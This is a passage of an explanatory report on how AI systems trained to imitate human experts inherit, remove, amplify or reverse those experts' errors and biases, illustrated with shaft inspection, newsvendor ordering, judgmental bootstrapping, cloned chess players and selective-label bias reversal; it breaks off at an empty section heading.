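# Errors and biases that AI systems inherit from the human experts they imitate

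## What is an inherited error?

An inherited error is a wrong decision that an AI system makes because the human experts it learned from made the same one. The term applies to systems that imitate expert judgement, such as software that sorts good parts from bad ones in a factory, steers a vehicle, proposes how much stock to order, or ranks patients and job applicants. Developers train many of these systems on records of what experts did. These records include mistakes as well as good decisions, and training that rewards agreement with the expert reinforces both.

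Researchers call the general approach imitation learning. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) define it as acquiring a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. Most methods aim only to replicate the expert's behaviour, though some try to improve on it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also warn that imperfect experts can introduce bias or error into the data, which the system may then repeat. In the rest of this report, "imitation model" means any model trained to give the decision a human expert gave in the same situation.

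### Building an imitation model

Suppose a plant machines steel shafts for pumps. At the end of the line, an inspector holds each shaft under a lamp and passes or rejects it. The specification allows scratches up to 0.10 mm deep. The plant's managers now want a camera and a model to do the inspector's job.

The simplest way to get there is behavioural cloning, which fits a model directly to recorded situations and the actions people took in them. The textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, sets it out as a short procedure. Collect expert demonstrations, choose a type of model, choose a loss function that measures the gap between the model's actions and the expert's, and adjust the model's parameters until the loss is small. In the plant, a camera photographs each shaft, $x_i$, and the software stores the inspector's verdict, $a_i$. After a few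 months there are $N$ such pairs. The engineers pick a neural network $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and search for the values that minimise

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(x_i),\, a_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer departs from the inspector's. Then they take shafts that they kept out of the training data and count how often model and inspector agree.

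That formula doesn't include the true condition of the shaft. If the inspector wrongly rejected a sound shaft, the model is penalized for passing it. The agreement count also leaves out the true condition. For example, when *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) put identical labelling errors into training and validation data, models still appeared to perform well with up to 25 percent of the labels wrong.

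### Why firms copy experts anyway

AI systems often have little to learn from except expert judgments. An inspector's verdict on a pump shaft is already in the log, but confirming it may mean waiting two years for the pump to seize or having a technician cut the shaft open, which destroys it. In robotics, the alternative is to let the machine learn by trial and error. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that real attempts take time, equipment, energy and often human supervision, and that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. Gammelli and colleagues argue for demonstration because an expert can sometimes show a task more easily or more safely than an engineer can program it or express it as a mathematical objective.

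A management setting is critical when a wrong decision can cause large losses or endanger people, and when little time remains to correct the decision once someone notices the error. Pass/fail inspection can be such a setting. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, point out that a false reject wastes a good product, while a false accept may let a defect travel further down the production process. If the product is a pump that cools a chemical reactor, a false accept is far worse. People want to avoid learning by trial and error in critical settings, so imitation is most attractive where a copied mistake would do the most harm.

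### Decision labels and outcome labels

A label is the answer that developers train the model to give for a case. A decision label records what the expert decided, here "pass" or "reject". An outcome label records what turned out to be true or happened afterwards, such as that the laboratory found a deep scratch or that the pump ran for five years.

Outcome labels are sometimes better than labels taken from experts' decisions, but they can leave out part of what a decision is meant to address. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where call workers decide which reports deserve an investigation. Models already in use there predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. Removal is a real sign of danger, but some children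 at risk need a different kind of help, and a model that predicts only removals can overlook them. The call workers' decisions contain some of the information that the outcome leaves out, but they also contain the workers' mistakes, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not treat them as a gold standard.

Outcome data may also exist only for cases in which the expert took a certain action, a problem researchers call selective labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic test, whose result exists only if a physician ordered it. In the plant, rejected shafts go to scrap, so nobody finds out whether they would have held. Field failures can reveal shafts that the inspector should have rejected, but not good shafts that she scrapped.

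Whether a model inherits a bias depends largely on which label the developers use. According to *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), the familiar result that biased data produce a biased algorithm can arise when developers train the algorithm to predict the human decision, or when they assume an outcome of zero for everyone the human did not select. Developers can easily make this assumption by accident. If a plant writes "defective" in its outcome column for every scrapped shaft, those entries record the decision to scrap the shaft rather than an observed outcome.

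### Noise, bias and the errors that experts share

Only some kinds of expert error matter much for a model. Random error, or noise, is variation in an expert's decisions on similar cases that averages out to zero. Systematic error, or bias, is error that an expert repeats in the same direction on similar cases. A systematic error may be individual, made by one expert, or shared, made by most or all of the experts in the training data.

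Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give these distinctions a mathematical form, which they adapt from psychology and survey research. They write the label that person $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true value, $\beta_j$ is error from the item itself (such as a blurred image), $\rho_i$ is the person's stable tendency and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary fluctuation from tiredness or distraction. In one of their illustrations of $\rho_i$, two people twice judge the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One is right both times and the other is wrong both times, because they differ in medical expertise.

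The plant's numbers might look like this. A polished shaft has a scratch 0.08 mm deep, so it should pass. Glare from the lamp makes scratches on polished steel look 0.03 mm deeper to everybody. One cautious inspector adds another 0.02 mm out of habit. On Monday her momentary error is −0.04 mm, she reads 0.09 and passes the shaft. On Tuesday it is +0.01 mm, she reads 0.14 and rejects the same shaft. Average her readings over many days and the momentary errors cancel, leaving 0.13. Average over a large crew whose personal habits point in different directions and those cancel as well, leaving 0.11. That is still over the limit. The glare survives every round of averaging, and a model fitted to the whole crew's verdicts will tend to scrap a good shaft. (A model fitted to many decisions does much of this averaging by itself, which is why noise tends to drop out.)

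The term $\beta_j$ applies to a single item, so one difficult shaft isn't enough to show a bias. It amounts to a shared systematic error only when it has the same sign across a whole class of similar items, such as every polished shaft the plant makes.

The trade magazine PharmTech (2010) described a company whose inspectors were rejecting stoppers for spots so small that supervisors sometimes couldn't see them even when they were pointed out. Without a reference to compare against, the inspectors had come to treat any visible dot as a defect. The company defined a minimum size and gave each operator a card with a printed chart for estimating spot size, and within one working shift the defect level fell back to between 2 and 5 percent. This is a single anecdote, and no model was involved. But a model trained on the inspectors' verdicts from before the chart would probably have learned to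 reject good stoppers, and the inspectors would have agreed with its decisions.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks. De-Arteaga and colleagues' own method learns from experts where they appear consistent, but the researchers concede that this consistency may come from shared erroneous beliefs or biases. They also concede that the observed data cannot show whether it does without a strong assumption about what the experts were trying to achieve.

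Settling it requires a reference standard, which is a source of right answers that does not depend on the experts the model imitates. For the shafts, this could be an instrument that traces the surface and measures the depth of the scratch.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every "ground truth", including measured ones, because somebody has to choose the instrument, its placement and the categories. They cite a widely used dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms whose makers labelled every species of unknown edibility "poisonous", so the dataset no longer shows which species those were. Their point is fair, and it applies to the plant, where an engineer chose the 0.10 mm limit. But a standard doesn't have to be perfectly objective to reveal inherited errors. The instrument may have faults of its own, as long as it doesn't share the inspectors'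 faults. A stylus, unlike the inspectors, is not affected by lamp glare.

A test set's labels can be independent of the system being tested and still contain errors from the procedure that produced them. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reports a test on 380 factory components, 276 conforming and 104 not. The labels came from the manufacturer's established quality procedure and were independent of the new system's predictions, so the system was not graded against its own output. But if the quality procedure consistently missed some kind of defect, the labels would miss it too.

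### Errors that come from somewhere else

When the shaft model gives a wrong answer, or one that looks wrong, the inspectors' mistakes are only one of four possible sources.

A fitting error comes from the model's own failure to learn what the expert did. For example, the training data might hold six examples of a rare crack, and the network might never learn the pattern even though the inspector caught all six. In tasks where each action affects the next situation, fitting errors can compound. Gammelli and colleagues describe how a cloned policy's small mistakes lead it into situations that the expert's demonstrations rarely or never covered, where it does even worse. If a vehicle drifts off the road this way, the error is not inherited, because the human driver stayed in the lane.

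*Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (Kang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes image-based quality control mathematically and splits the error in the estimated likelihood of a defect into two parts. One part depends on how fast the network converges, and the other depends on the rate of wrong labels. More images shrink the first part but do not by themselves lower the share of labels that are wrong.

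A wrong label does not always reflect a wrong judgement. The inspector may have decided correctly and pressed the wrong button, or the software may have attached her verdict to the next shaft along. These are recording errors, and Kang and colleagues name negligence by quality staff as one cause of mislabelled images. The other cause they name, poor image resolution, is harder to classify, because someone labelling from a blurred picture may be misjudging the part and not just misrecording the verdict. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025), a study of used parts being returned to service, handled accidental mislabels and borderline cases in separate steps. The team first trained models on part of the data and searched for accidental mislabels among the cases where predictions contradicted labels. They then re-examined 635 samples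 near the border between acceptable and unacceptable and changed 106 of the labels, about one in six. Only the first step specifically targets recording errors, because changing the verdict on a borderline part means reconsidering a judgement.

The remaining source is the easiest to misread. Suppose the inspector rejects a shaft whose scratch is well within the limit. She may have felt a burr that the camera cannot show, or she may be deliberately applying a stricter standard because she knows the batch is going to a hospital. Her decision differs from the specification because her information or her goal differs, so it is not a mistake. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) explains that systematic mistakes by doctors, judges and managers are hard to establish because researchers do not know the decision makers' preferences or what information they had.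 A model that copies such rejections from photographs alone can still wrongly reject smooth shafts that happen to look similar, because the photographs leave out what the inspector felt or knew.

One way to find the source of a wrong decision is to imagine retraining the model with correct answers in place of the suspect labels. If the model would still make the wrong decision, the cause is the fitting or an input that lacks something the model needs. Otherwise, the labels were the cause, and we still need to find out whether the expert misjudged the part or the log recorded her judgment incorrectly.

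### Language models

Large language models absorb human judgement from more scattered sources. Their developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of general writing, then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. Neither stage requires a table of cases with an expert's decision beside each one. If someone at the plant describes a scratch to a general-purpose language model and asks for a verdict, the answer may reflect engineering textbooks, maintenance manuals, forum posts by people who have never handled a pump shaft, and the raters' preferences.

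Högberg and colleagues note that about 40 contractors supplied the judgements used to adjust a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and that its developers called this group "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect. Knowing who the raters were would not help the plant much, because they judged answers rather than inspecting shafts. A common misconception about scratches could enter the model because many texts repeat it, because raters prefer answers that sound familiar, or both.

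For the imitation model, an engineer can list every polished shaft that a given inspector rejected in March and measure any still in the scrap bin, but no such list exists for the language model. The plant can still find the language model's wrong verdicts by checking them against the surface-tracing instrument, but it will struggle to tell whose errors they are. The difference narrows if the plant trains the language model further on its own inspectors' verdicts. The plant then has an imitation model for that task, with a log it can check, built on top of everything the language model had already absorbed.

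## Why does a model copy some expert errors and remove others?

As the shaft example showed, a model fitted to many decisions tends to lose the experts' noise and keep the bias they share. That explanation is often enough, but it leaves out two effects. Adding a column to the data can change whether a model copies a particular mistake. A model can also turn a mistake that experts make slightly more than half the time into one it makes every time.

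### Decisions that are numbers

Suppose the expert's decision is a number, such as an estimated scratch depth or a quantity to order. Write the decision in situation $x$ as

$$d = g(x) + b(x) + e.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the right answer, $b(x)$ is the expert's bias in situations of that kind, and $e$ is noise, which averages zero over cases that look the same to the model. The engineers choose a model $f$ and penalise the square of the gap between $f(x)$ and $d$. Over many cases with the same $x$, the average penalty is

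$$E\big[(f-d)^2\big] = (f-g-b)^2 \;-\; 2(f-g-b)\,E[e] \;+\; E[e^2].$$

The middle term is zero because the noise averages zero. The last term measures how much the expert scatters, and no choice of $f$ changes it. Training can therefore shrink only the term $(f-g-b)^2$, which reaches zero when

$$f(x) = g(x) + b(x).$$

So a perfectly trained model gives the expert's average decision, which removes the noise but keeps the bias. More data won't remove the bias, because the log contains only the sum of $g$ and $b$. If the right answer were five units lower and the bias five units higher, every entry in the log would be unchanged.

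Real logs are finite, so averaging leaves some noise. With $n$ similar cases and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If the shaft inspectors' momentary errors have a standard deviation of 0.038 mm, averaging over a hundred similar shafts reduces the remaining error to about 0.004 mm, far less than the 0.03 mm error from lamp glare.

When the log contains decisions from several experts, $b(x)$ is the average of their biases, weighted by the share of cases each one decided. If one inspector reads 0.02 mm too deep, another reads 0.02 mm too shallow, and they split the work evenly, their errors cancel out. If the first inspector handled 80 percent of the shafts, the model reads 0.012 mm too deep.

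### The newsvendor problem

A newsvendor must decide in the morning how many papers to buy, before she knows how many she can sell, and unsold papers are worthless by evening. Operations researchers use this as the standard model of any stock that a firm must order before it knows the demand. It is useful here because we can calculate the right order, and so work out the cost of the bias and the cost of the noise separately.

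Let demand be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 300. Each unit sells for 12 and costs 3, and leftovers have no salvage value. If the manager orders $q$, demand falls short of the order with probability $q/300$, and when it does, she has $q/2$ units left over on average. Expected sales are therefore $q - q^2/600$, and expected profit is

$$12\left(q - \frac{q^2}{600}\right) - 3q \;=\; 9q - \frac{q^2}{50} \;=\; 1012.5 - \frac{(q-225)^2}{50}.$$

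The best order is 225, above the average demand of 150, because a missed sale costs 9 and a leftover unit costs only 3.

In experiments, people tend to order too little stock when the profit margin is high and too much when it is low. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) traces this finding to experiments that Schweitzer and Cachon published in 2000, and reports the same pattern in language models. One explanation it cites is that people start from average demand and don't move far enough away from it.

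Suppose a manager's orders average 180, with a standard deviation of 40. The best order is 225, which earns 1012.5, and profit falls with the square of the distance from it. Her average loss is $(45^2 + 40^2)/50 = 72.5$, of which 40.5 comes from bias and 32 from noise, so she earns 940 on average. A clone trained on her orders always orders 180. This removes the loss from noise but not the loss from bias, so the clone earns 972.

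When the firm compares the clone with the manager's record, it finds that profit rises by more than 3 percent and has every reason to be pleased. But the comparison doesn't reveal the other 40.5. To find it, someone has to work out the best order from the costs and the spread of demand. That best order is a reference standard in the sense used earlier.

Average orders can also mislead. Suppose the firm also stocks a product that sells for 12 but costs 9. The best order is now 75, with an expected profit of 112.5. The manager again drifts toward 150, this time from below, and orders 120 on average. Her clone also orders 120, for an expected profit of 72, so the bias costs more than a third of the available profit. Yet the manager's orders across the two products average 150, the same as the best orders, so an auditor who compares only the totals will find no bias.

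Whether an error counts as noise also depends on what the model gets as input. Liu and colleagues describe a habit called demand-chasing, in which people overreact to the latest demand figure. Suppose this habit accounts for all of the manager's scatter on the high-margin product. Each week she starts at 180 and adds 46 percent of the gap between last week's demand and 150. Weekly demand has a standard deviation of about 87, so her orders vary with a standard deviation of about 40, exactly as before. If the model doesn't receive last week's demand, the chasing looks random, training averages it away, and the clone earns 972. If a diligent engineer adds last week's demand to the inputs, the model can predict the chasing and copies it. That clone earns 940, no more than the manager. (This assumes that one week's demand tells you nothing about the next. If it did, some of the chasing would be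 good sense.)

Removing an input can also make a clone worse. A clone trained without the unit cost, on equal numbers of orders for both products, will order 150 of each. It then earns 900 on the high-margin product, which is less than the manager earns, and nothing on the other. It earns less because it lacks the unit cost, which the manager knew, not because of her bias.

### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

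Psychologists worked out much of this in the 1960s, while studying how clinicians make diagnoses. Their framework, the lens model, goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A judge looks at some cues, such as test scores, and makes a judgement. The truth depends on the cues too, to some degree. Researchers fit two linear regressions on the same cues, one predicting the judgement and the other predicting the truth, and compare them. The lens model equation connects the pieces:

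$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

- $r_a$, or achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- $R_e$ is how well a linear combination of the cues can predict the truth.
- $R_s$ is how well a linear combination of the cues can predict the judge. Researchers usually read it as consistency.
- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, so it measures how well the judge's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting.
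- $C$ is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge knows something true that the linear model of her misses.

In judgmental bootstrapping, the regression fitted to the judge takes over the judge's job. (The name has nothing to do with the statistical method of resampling.) Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, had already derived production rules from managers' own past decisions. Since the regression applies its weights with perfect consistency, its accuracy is $G R_e$. Subtract the judge's accuracy, and the model comes out ahead when

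$$G\,R_e\,(1-R_s) \;>\; C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

The left side is what the judge loses through inconsistency, and the right side is what she knows that the linear model drops.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, checked which side is bigger in practice. His data covered 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, roughly half diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on the patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression to predict that psychologist's ratings from the 11 questionnaire scores, without using the diagnoses.

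The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's .31. The most accurate psychologist reached .39 and the most accurate model .43. Models also generally did better than the psychologists on new cases when Goldberg built the models from a small set of cases. The gains are small, about what the condition predicts. For the typical psychologist, $G$ was .68, $R_e$ was .46, $R_s$ was .77 and $C$ was .08, so the left side is about .07 and the right side about .05.

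Goldberg then averaged all 29 ratings of each patient into a composite psychologist, and the model's advantage disappeared. The composite reached .35 and a model of it only .33. Averaging across people had already removed most of the inconsistency, raising $R_s$ to .89, so modelling the composite could remove little more and still lost some valid judgement.

The composite judgments of the 29 psychologists show the effect of shared errors. A model of the composite is free of inconsistency and of most individual quirks, but its predictions correlated only .33 with the diagnoses, while the best linear use of the same 11 scores would have correlated .46. The gap comes from $G$, which was .72 for the composite. The psychologists as a group weighted the scores differently from the way that best fit the diagnoses, and pooling their judgments did not remove that difference.

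Such a study can miss two kinds of error. Lens model studies can detect badly weighted cues but not a constant offset, because a correlation doesn't change if the judge adds the same amount to every judgement. An inspector who reads every scratch exactly 0.03 mm too deep would score a perfect 1. The second kind is an error that the judges share with the reference standard. Goldberg's standard was a set of clinical diagnoses, so if the diagnosing staff and the 29 psychologists shared a mistaken idea of psychosis, the study would have counted that mistake as accuracy.

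### How often the model wins, and when it loses

Later reviews mostly agree with Goldberg about the direction of the effect. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, counted eight comparisons in which bootstrapping was more accurate than the experts, one in which it was less accurate and two ties. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled almost 320,000 individual judgements from 78 papers, covering 259 task environments (249 in the 2008 journal version). On average the judges' achievement was .55, while models of them would have reached .64. Mean consistency was .80 and mean $G$ was .81, so the judges both applied their rules inconsistently and chose imperfect rules, and bootstrapping corrects only the inconsistency.

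The .64 may be slightly too high. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it from the product $G R_e$, and they acknowledge that only a test on new cases can establish how accurate such models are. Many of the experimental papers also gave no value for $C$, so Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero. That is reasonable for artificial laboratory tasks, but it removes the only term that favours the human.

The model's advantage shrank with experience, from .11 over novices to .05 over people with some training and .01 over experts. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that expertise lets people use nonlinear elements that a linear model of them can't capture. This fits the averages for $C$, which were .17 in the expert environments and .03 in the novice ones, though only 27 of the environments involved experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers 35 studies in which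 judges got no feedback or chance to learn. It reports a similar split, .12 for novices and .03 for experts, with a confidence interval for experts from −.07 to .10. Kaufmann and Wittmann did not regard this as clear evidence that expertise makes a difference.

Firms mostly want to copy experienced people. On this evidence, a linear copy of an experienced person is about as accurate as the original, so copying can save labour but probably won't improve decisions by itself.

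Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) concludes that bootstrapping will improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can apply it "blindly" where no record of the truth exists. The inequality above shows the exceptions. If the judge is already very consistent, the model has almost no inconsistency to remove. If she has good information that isn't among the recorded cues, a model that copies her from those cues alone does worse than she does. Karelaia and Hogarth found that models had a smaller advantage when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves than when an experimenter gave them the values. An inspector who picks up each shaft and feels for burrs is more like the judges who had to find their own cues.

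The worst case is a judge whose weighting is so wrong that $G$ is negative. Her inconsistency then partly protects her, because it makes her judgements follow her bad rule less closely, whereas a model of her applies the rule every time. Goldberg's statement of the model's advantage assumes that the judge has some positive validity.

Models of experts sometimes do worse than the experts themselves. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection of 52 tasks, the model came out ahead in 42. In one study, ten clinicians estimated people's IQ from the results of Rorschach inkblot tests, and models of the clinicians did worse than the clinicians by .17 and .14 on two tasks. In another, models of 16 insurance agency managers were .08 worse than the managers at predicting which salesmen would succeed.

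Most imitation models today are not linear. A neural network can copy a rule in which the meaning of one cue depends on another, so it should lose less of the expert's valid judgement. Ganzach (1998) points to Goldberg's clinicians as evidence that nonlinear rules can add accuracy beyond linear ones. But the same flexibility can also let a network copy a clinician's habit of overreacting to a meaningless combination of symptoms, which a linear model would have dropped along with her valid judgements about informative combinations.

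### Yes-or-no decisions

Averaging works differently when the decision is pass or fail, because an inspector can't partly pass a shaft. In the polished-shaft example, the limit on scratch depth is 0.10 mm, and glare makes every scratch look 0.03 mm deeper. We assume the inspectors' momentary errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.038 mm.

A 0.05 mm scratch on a shaft looks 0.08 mm deep on average. An inspector rejects the shaft only if her momentary error exceeds 0.02 mm, which happens about 30 percent of the time. A 0.08 mm scratch looks 0.11 mm deep on average, and inspectors reject a shaft with one about 60 percent of the time. Both shafts are good, so all of these rejections are mistakes.

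A model trained on the inspectors' verdicts estimates a rejection probability of 0.3 for shafts with a 0.05 mm scratch and 0.6 for shafts with a 0.08 mm scratch. The software then usually chooses the more likely verdict. It therefore passes every shaft with a 0.05 mm scratch, which eliminates an error that the inspectors made 30 percent of the time. It also rejects every shaft with a 0.08 mm scratch, so an error that they made 60 percent of the time now occurs every time. If the software instead drew its verdicts at random using the estimated probabilities, both error rates would match the inspectors'.

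The effect on overall accuracy depends on the mix of shafts. If 90 percent have the shallow scratch, the inspectors are wrong on 33 percent of all shafts and the model on only 10 percent. At an even split, the inspectors are wrong on 45 percent and the model on 50. In the favourable mix, the firm gets a large improvement, but one class of good shafts can never pass. Human inspectors had a 40 percent chance of passing such a shaft on a second look, whereas the model repeats its wrong verdict.

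To avoid missing defects, a plant may also set the software to reject anything with a probability of rejection above 0.2. This lower threshold turns the 30 percent error into a 100 percent error as well, because the probabilities describe the inspectors' verdicts. It would be a sensible precaution if they described real defects.

### Cloned pilots and chess players

Around 1990, Donald Michie, Claude Sammut and colleagues saw models remove some expert errors when they cloned people who were balancing a pole or flying a simulated aircraft. They logged a person's control movements, had a program build a decision tree (a branching set of if-then tests) from the log, and then used the tree to do the same task. Some clones performed more smoothly than the people who had trained them, which the researchers called the clean-up effect. A pilot's log contains twitches and late corrections that follow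 no pattern, and a tree that keeps only well-supported branches leaves them out. But smooth flying is weak evidence that a clone is unbiased, because a clone of a pilot who always begins her descent too late will also begin too late, even if it flies more smoothly than she does.

Chess offers a better test because ratings measure strength independently of anyone's opinion of the moves. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network that only imitates players can become stronger than all of them. They trained networks of 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess to continue the written record of a game, one character at a time. One network got games only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The networks received no board, no rules and no ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess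 program, at three of its weaker settings.

Zhang and colleagues began by proving that if experts contribute equally and the network samples its moves in the proportions it learned, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. The temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the system favours likely options, can change this. In its usual form, temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales. At a temperature of 1, error rates of 30 and 60 percent stay the same. At 0.5 they become about 16 and 69 percent, and at 0.1 about 0.02 and 98 percent. Near zero, the network almost always plays the most common move, so the players in the data are in effect voting on each move.

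With the temperature at 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. To see where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games by the 1000 network. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from about 23 to 30 percent. This fits how weak players lose, which is by playing reasonably until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, taking the network's most likely move works like a vote among them and removes most of the blunders.

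The right answer can win with a smaller share of the vote in chess than in pass/fail inspection, because the wrong votes can be split among several moves. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low-temperature model beats every one of its experts when each expert is right in a separate area and guesses at random elsewhere, provided the test covers at least two of the areas. For example, if one of five experts knows the right move and the other four guess among ten possible moves, the right move gets 28 percent of the vote and each wrong move gets 8 percent. The model then always plays the right move, even though the experts as a group choose a wrong one 72 percent of the time. But if two of the four guessers always choose the same wrong move, that move gets 44 percent, the right move drops to 24 percent, and the model plays the wrong move every time.

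This may be why the third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not get past that rating. Zhang and colleagues propose that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. If they are right, much of the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players would be shared error, which a vote cannot remove. In support, they measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found that variety fell as the rating ceiling rose. However, the measure covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middlegame.

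The two successful networks levelled off near 1500 and the third failed to pass it, but this could also happen if a network of this size can learn only so much chess from text. Training a larger network on the same games would help to distinguish this explanation from shared error. If the larger network also stalled at 1500, shared error would look more likely.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which they controlled the errors. They created five artificial experts, each with its own fixed, slightly wrong rule for sorting data into ten classes, and trained a simple model on their mixed labels. At low temperature, the model beat the best expert when the rules differed enough from one another. Because each expert's errors were systematic, this result shows that voting can remove individual bias as well as noise. The researchers could not test shared bias, because they drew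 the experts' errors independently.

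## When is expert bias inherited, reversed or amplified?

The models in the previous section learned from experts' decisions. Developers can sometimes train on outcomes instead, but an expert's decisions may still determine which outcomes they can observe. The model can then inherit her bias in a weaker form, or even learn the opposite bias.

A hypothetical plant buys castings from two suppliers, A and B. Each sends 1,000 parts, of which 100 have a hidden crack. An inspector taps every part, listens to the ring and flags those she suspects are cracked. A technician cuts the flagged parts open, and the rest go straight into production. The inspector has a low opinion of supplier B. She flags 100 parts from A, of which 80 are cracked, and 200 from B, of which 90 are cracked.

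The plant now wants a model that estimates how likely a part is to be faulty. The log records the supplier's name, the inspector's decision and the technician's finding, but nothing about the ring. The developers could train on this log in three ways, and the model would rate the suppliers differently in each case.

| Training label | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to flag | 10% | 20% |
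| The technician's finding, flagged parts only | 80% | 45% |
| The technician's finding, with unflagged parts entered as sound | 8% | 9% |
| True fault rate | 10% | 10% |

Suppliers A and B are equally good, but if the plant can afford to cut open parts from only one of them, the choice of label determines which one. A model trained to predict the inspector's decisions leads the plant to B. A model trained with unflagged parts labeled as sound also leads to B, but by a narrow margin. A model trained only on the flagged parts leads to A by a wide margin.

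### Why the bias can reverse

The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth worked out the general pattern in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, using police searches as their main example. An officer gains 1 for finding contraband and pays a cost $c$ for each search. A biased officer also gets an extra payoff $\tau$ from searching African Americans, which may come from preferences, costs or misperceptions. The officer searches a person when

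$$P(\text{contraband} \mid X, U, R) \;\ge\; c - \tau R.$$

$X$ is what the records contain, such as age and location, and $U$ is what the officer notices but nobody records, such as how the person behaves. $R$ is 1 for African Americans and 0 for whites. Bias therefore lowers the threshold for searching one group. The data have selective labels, since only a search reveals whether someone was carrying contraband.

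The inspector hears how each part rings, but the log doesn't record it. Suppose each supplier's thousand parts include 100 that sound dull, of which 80 are faulty, and 100 that sound slightly dull, of which 10 are faulty. The other 800 ring clearly, and 10 of them are faulty. Let $c$ be 0.30. An unbiased inspector flags only the dull parts. With a bias of 0.25 against supplier B, her threshold for B's parts drops to 0.05, so she also flags the slightly dull ones, which produces the log above. With a bias of 0.30, she flags all of B's parts.

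| Bias against B | B's parts flagged | Rate from decisions | Rate from flagged parts | Rate with unflagged parts as sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 200 | 20% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Supplier A's figures stay at 10, 80 and 8 percent throughout.

When the inspector is choosy, the parts she flags are unusually bad in a way that isn't recorded in the log, and a model trained on them overestimates the risk of ordinary parts. Bias against B makes her less choosy about parts from B, so more ordinary ones get into the training data and B's estimated risk falls. Rambachan and Roth call this result, their Theorem 1, bias reversal. The model becomes more favourable to a group as the expert becomes more biased against it.

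The proof takes one line. Let $\mu$ be the average risk of people with the same recorded characteristics, and let $U^*$ be the amount by which the hidden information moves the expert's estimate away from that average. Among the cases she selects from the disfavoured group, the average outcome is

$$\mu + E\big[U^* \mid U^* \ge c - \tau - \mu\big].$$

Raising $\tau$ lowers the threshold that $U^*$ must exceed, so the average of the values above it falls or stays the same. For B's parts, $\mu$ is 0.10. The ring adds 0.70 for a dull part and nothing for a slightly dull one. Flagging only dull parts gives 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80, and flagging equal numbers of dull and slightly dull parts gives 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45.

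The model is still unfair and inaccurate after the reversal. The 45 percent figure is far above B's true fault rate, and A now looks almost twice as risky as an equally good competitor.

Theorem 2 shows that a model trained on the expert's decisions inherits the expert's bias. A lower threshold for searching the disfavoured group means more searches of that group, so the model's score for it rises with the bias. Theorem 3 shows that the same thing happens when developers enter a zero for everyone the expert passed over. In the parts example, however, entering unflagged parts as sound makes B look worse only because more of A's faults go uncounted. B's rate of 9 percent is closer to the truth than A's 8 percent, because the inspector's suspicion led her to find more of B's faults.

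Bias can also reduce the number of recorded outcomes. A hiring manager who is biased against a group sets a higher bar for it, so the few members she hires are exceptionally good, often for reasons that their applications don't show. A model trained on employees' performance then overestimates and favours other applicants from that group. Conversely, if a manager deliberately lowers the bar to help a group, a model trained on the performance of those she hired could be biased against it.

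### What each result assumes

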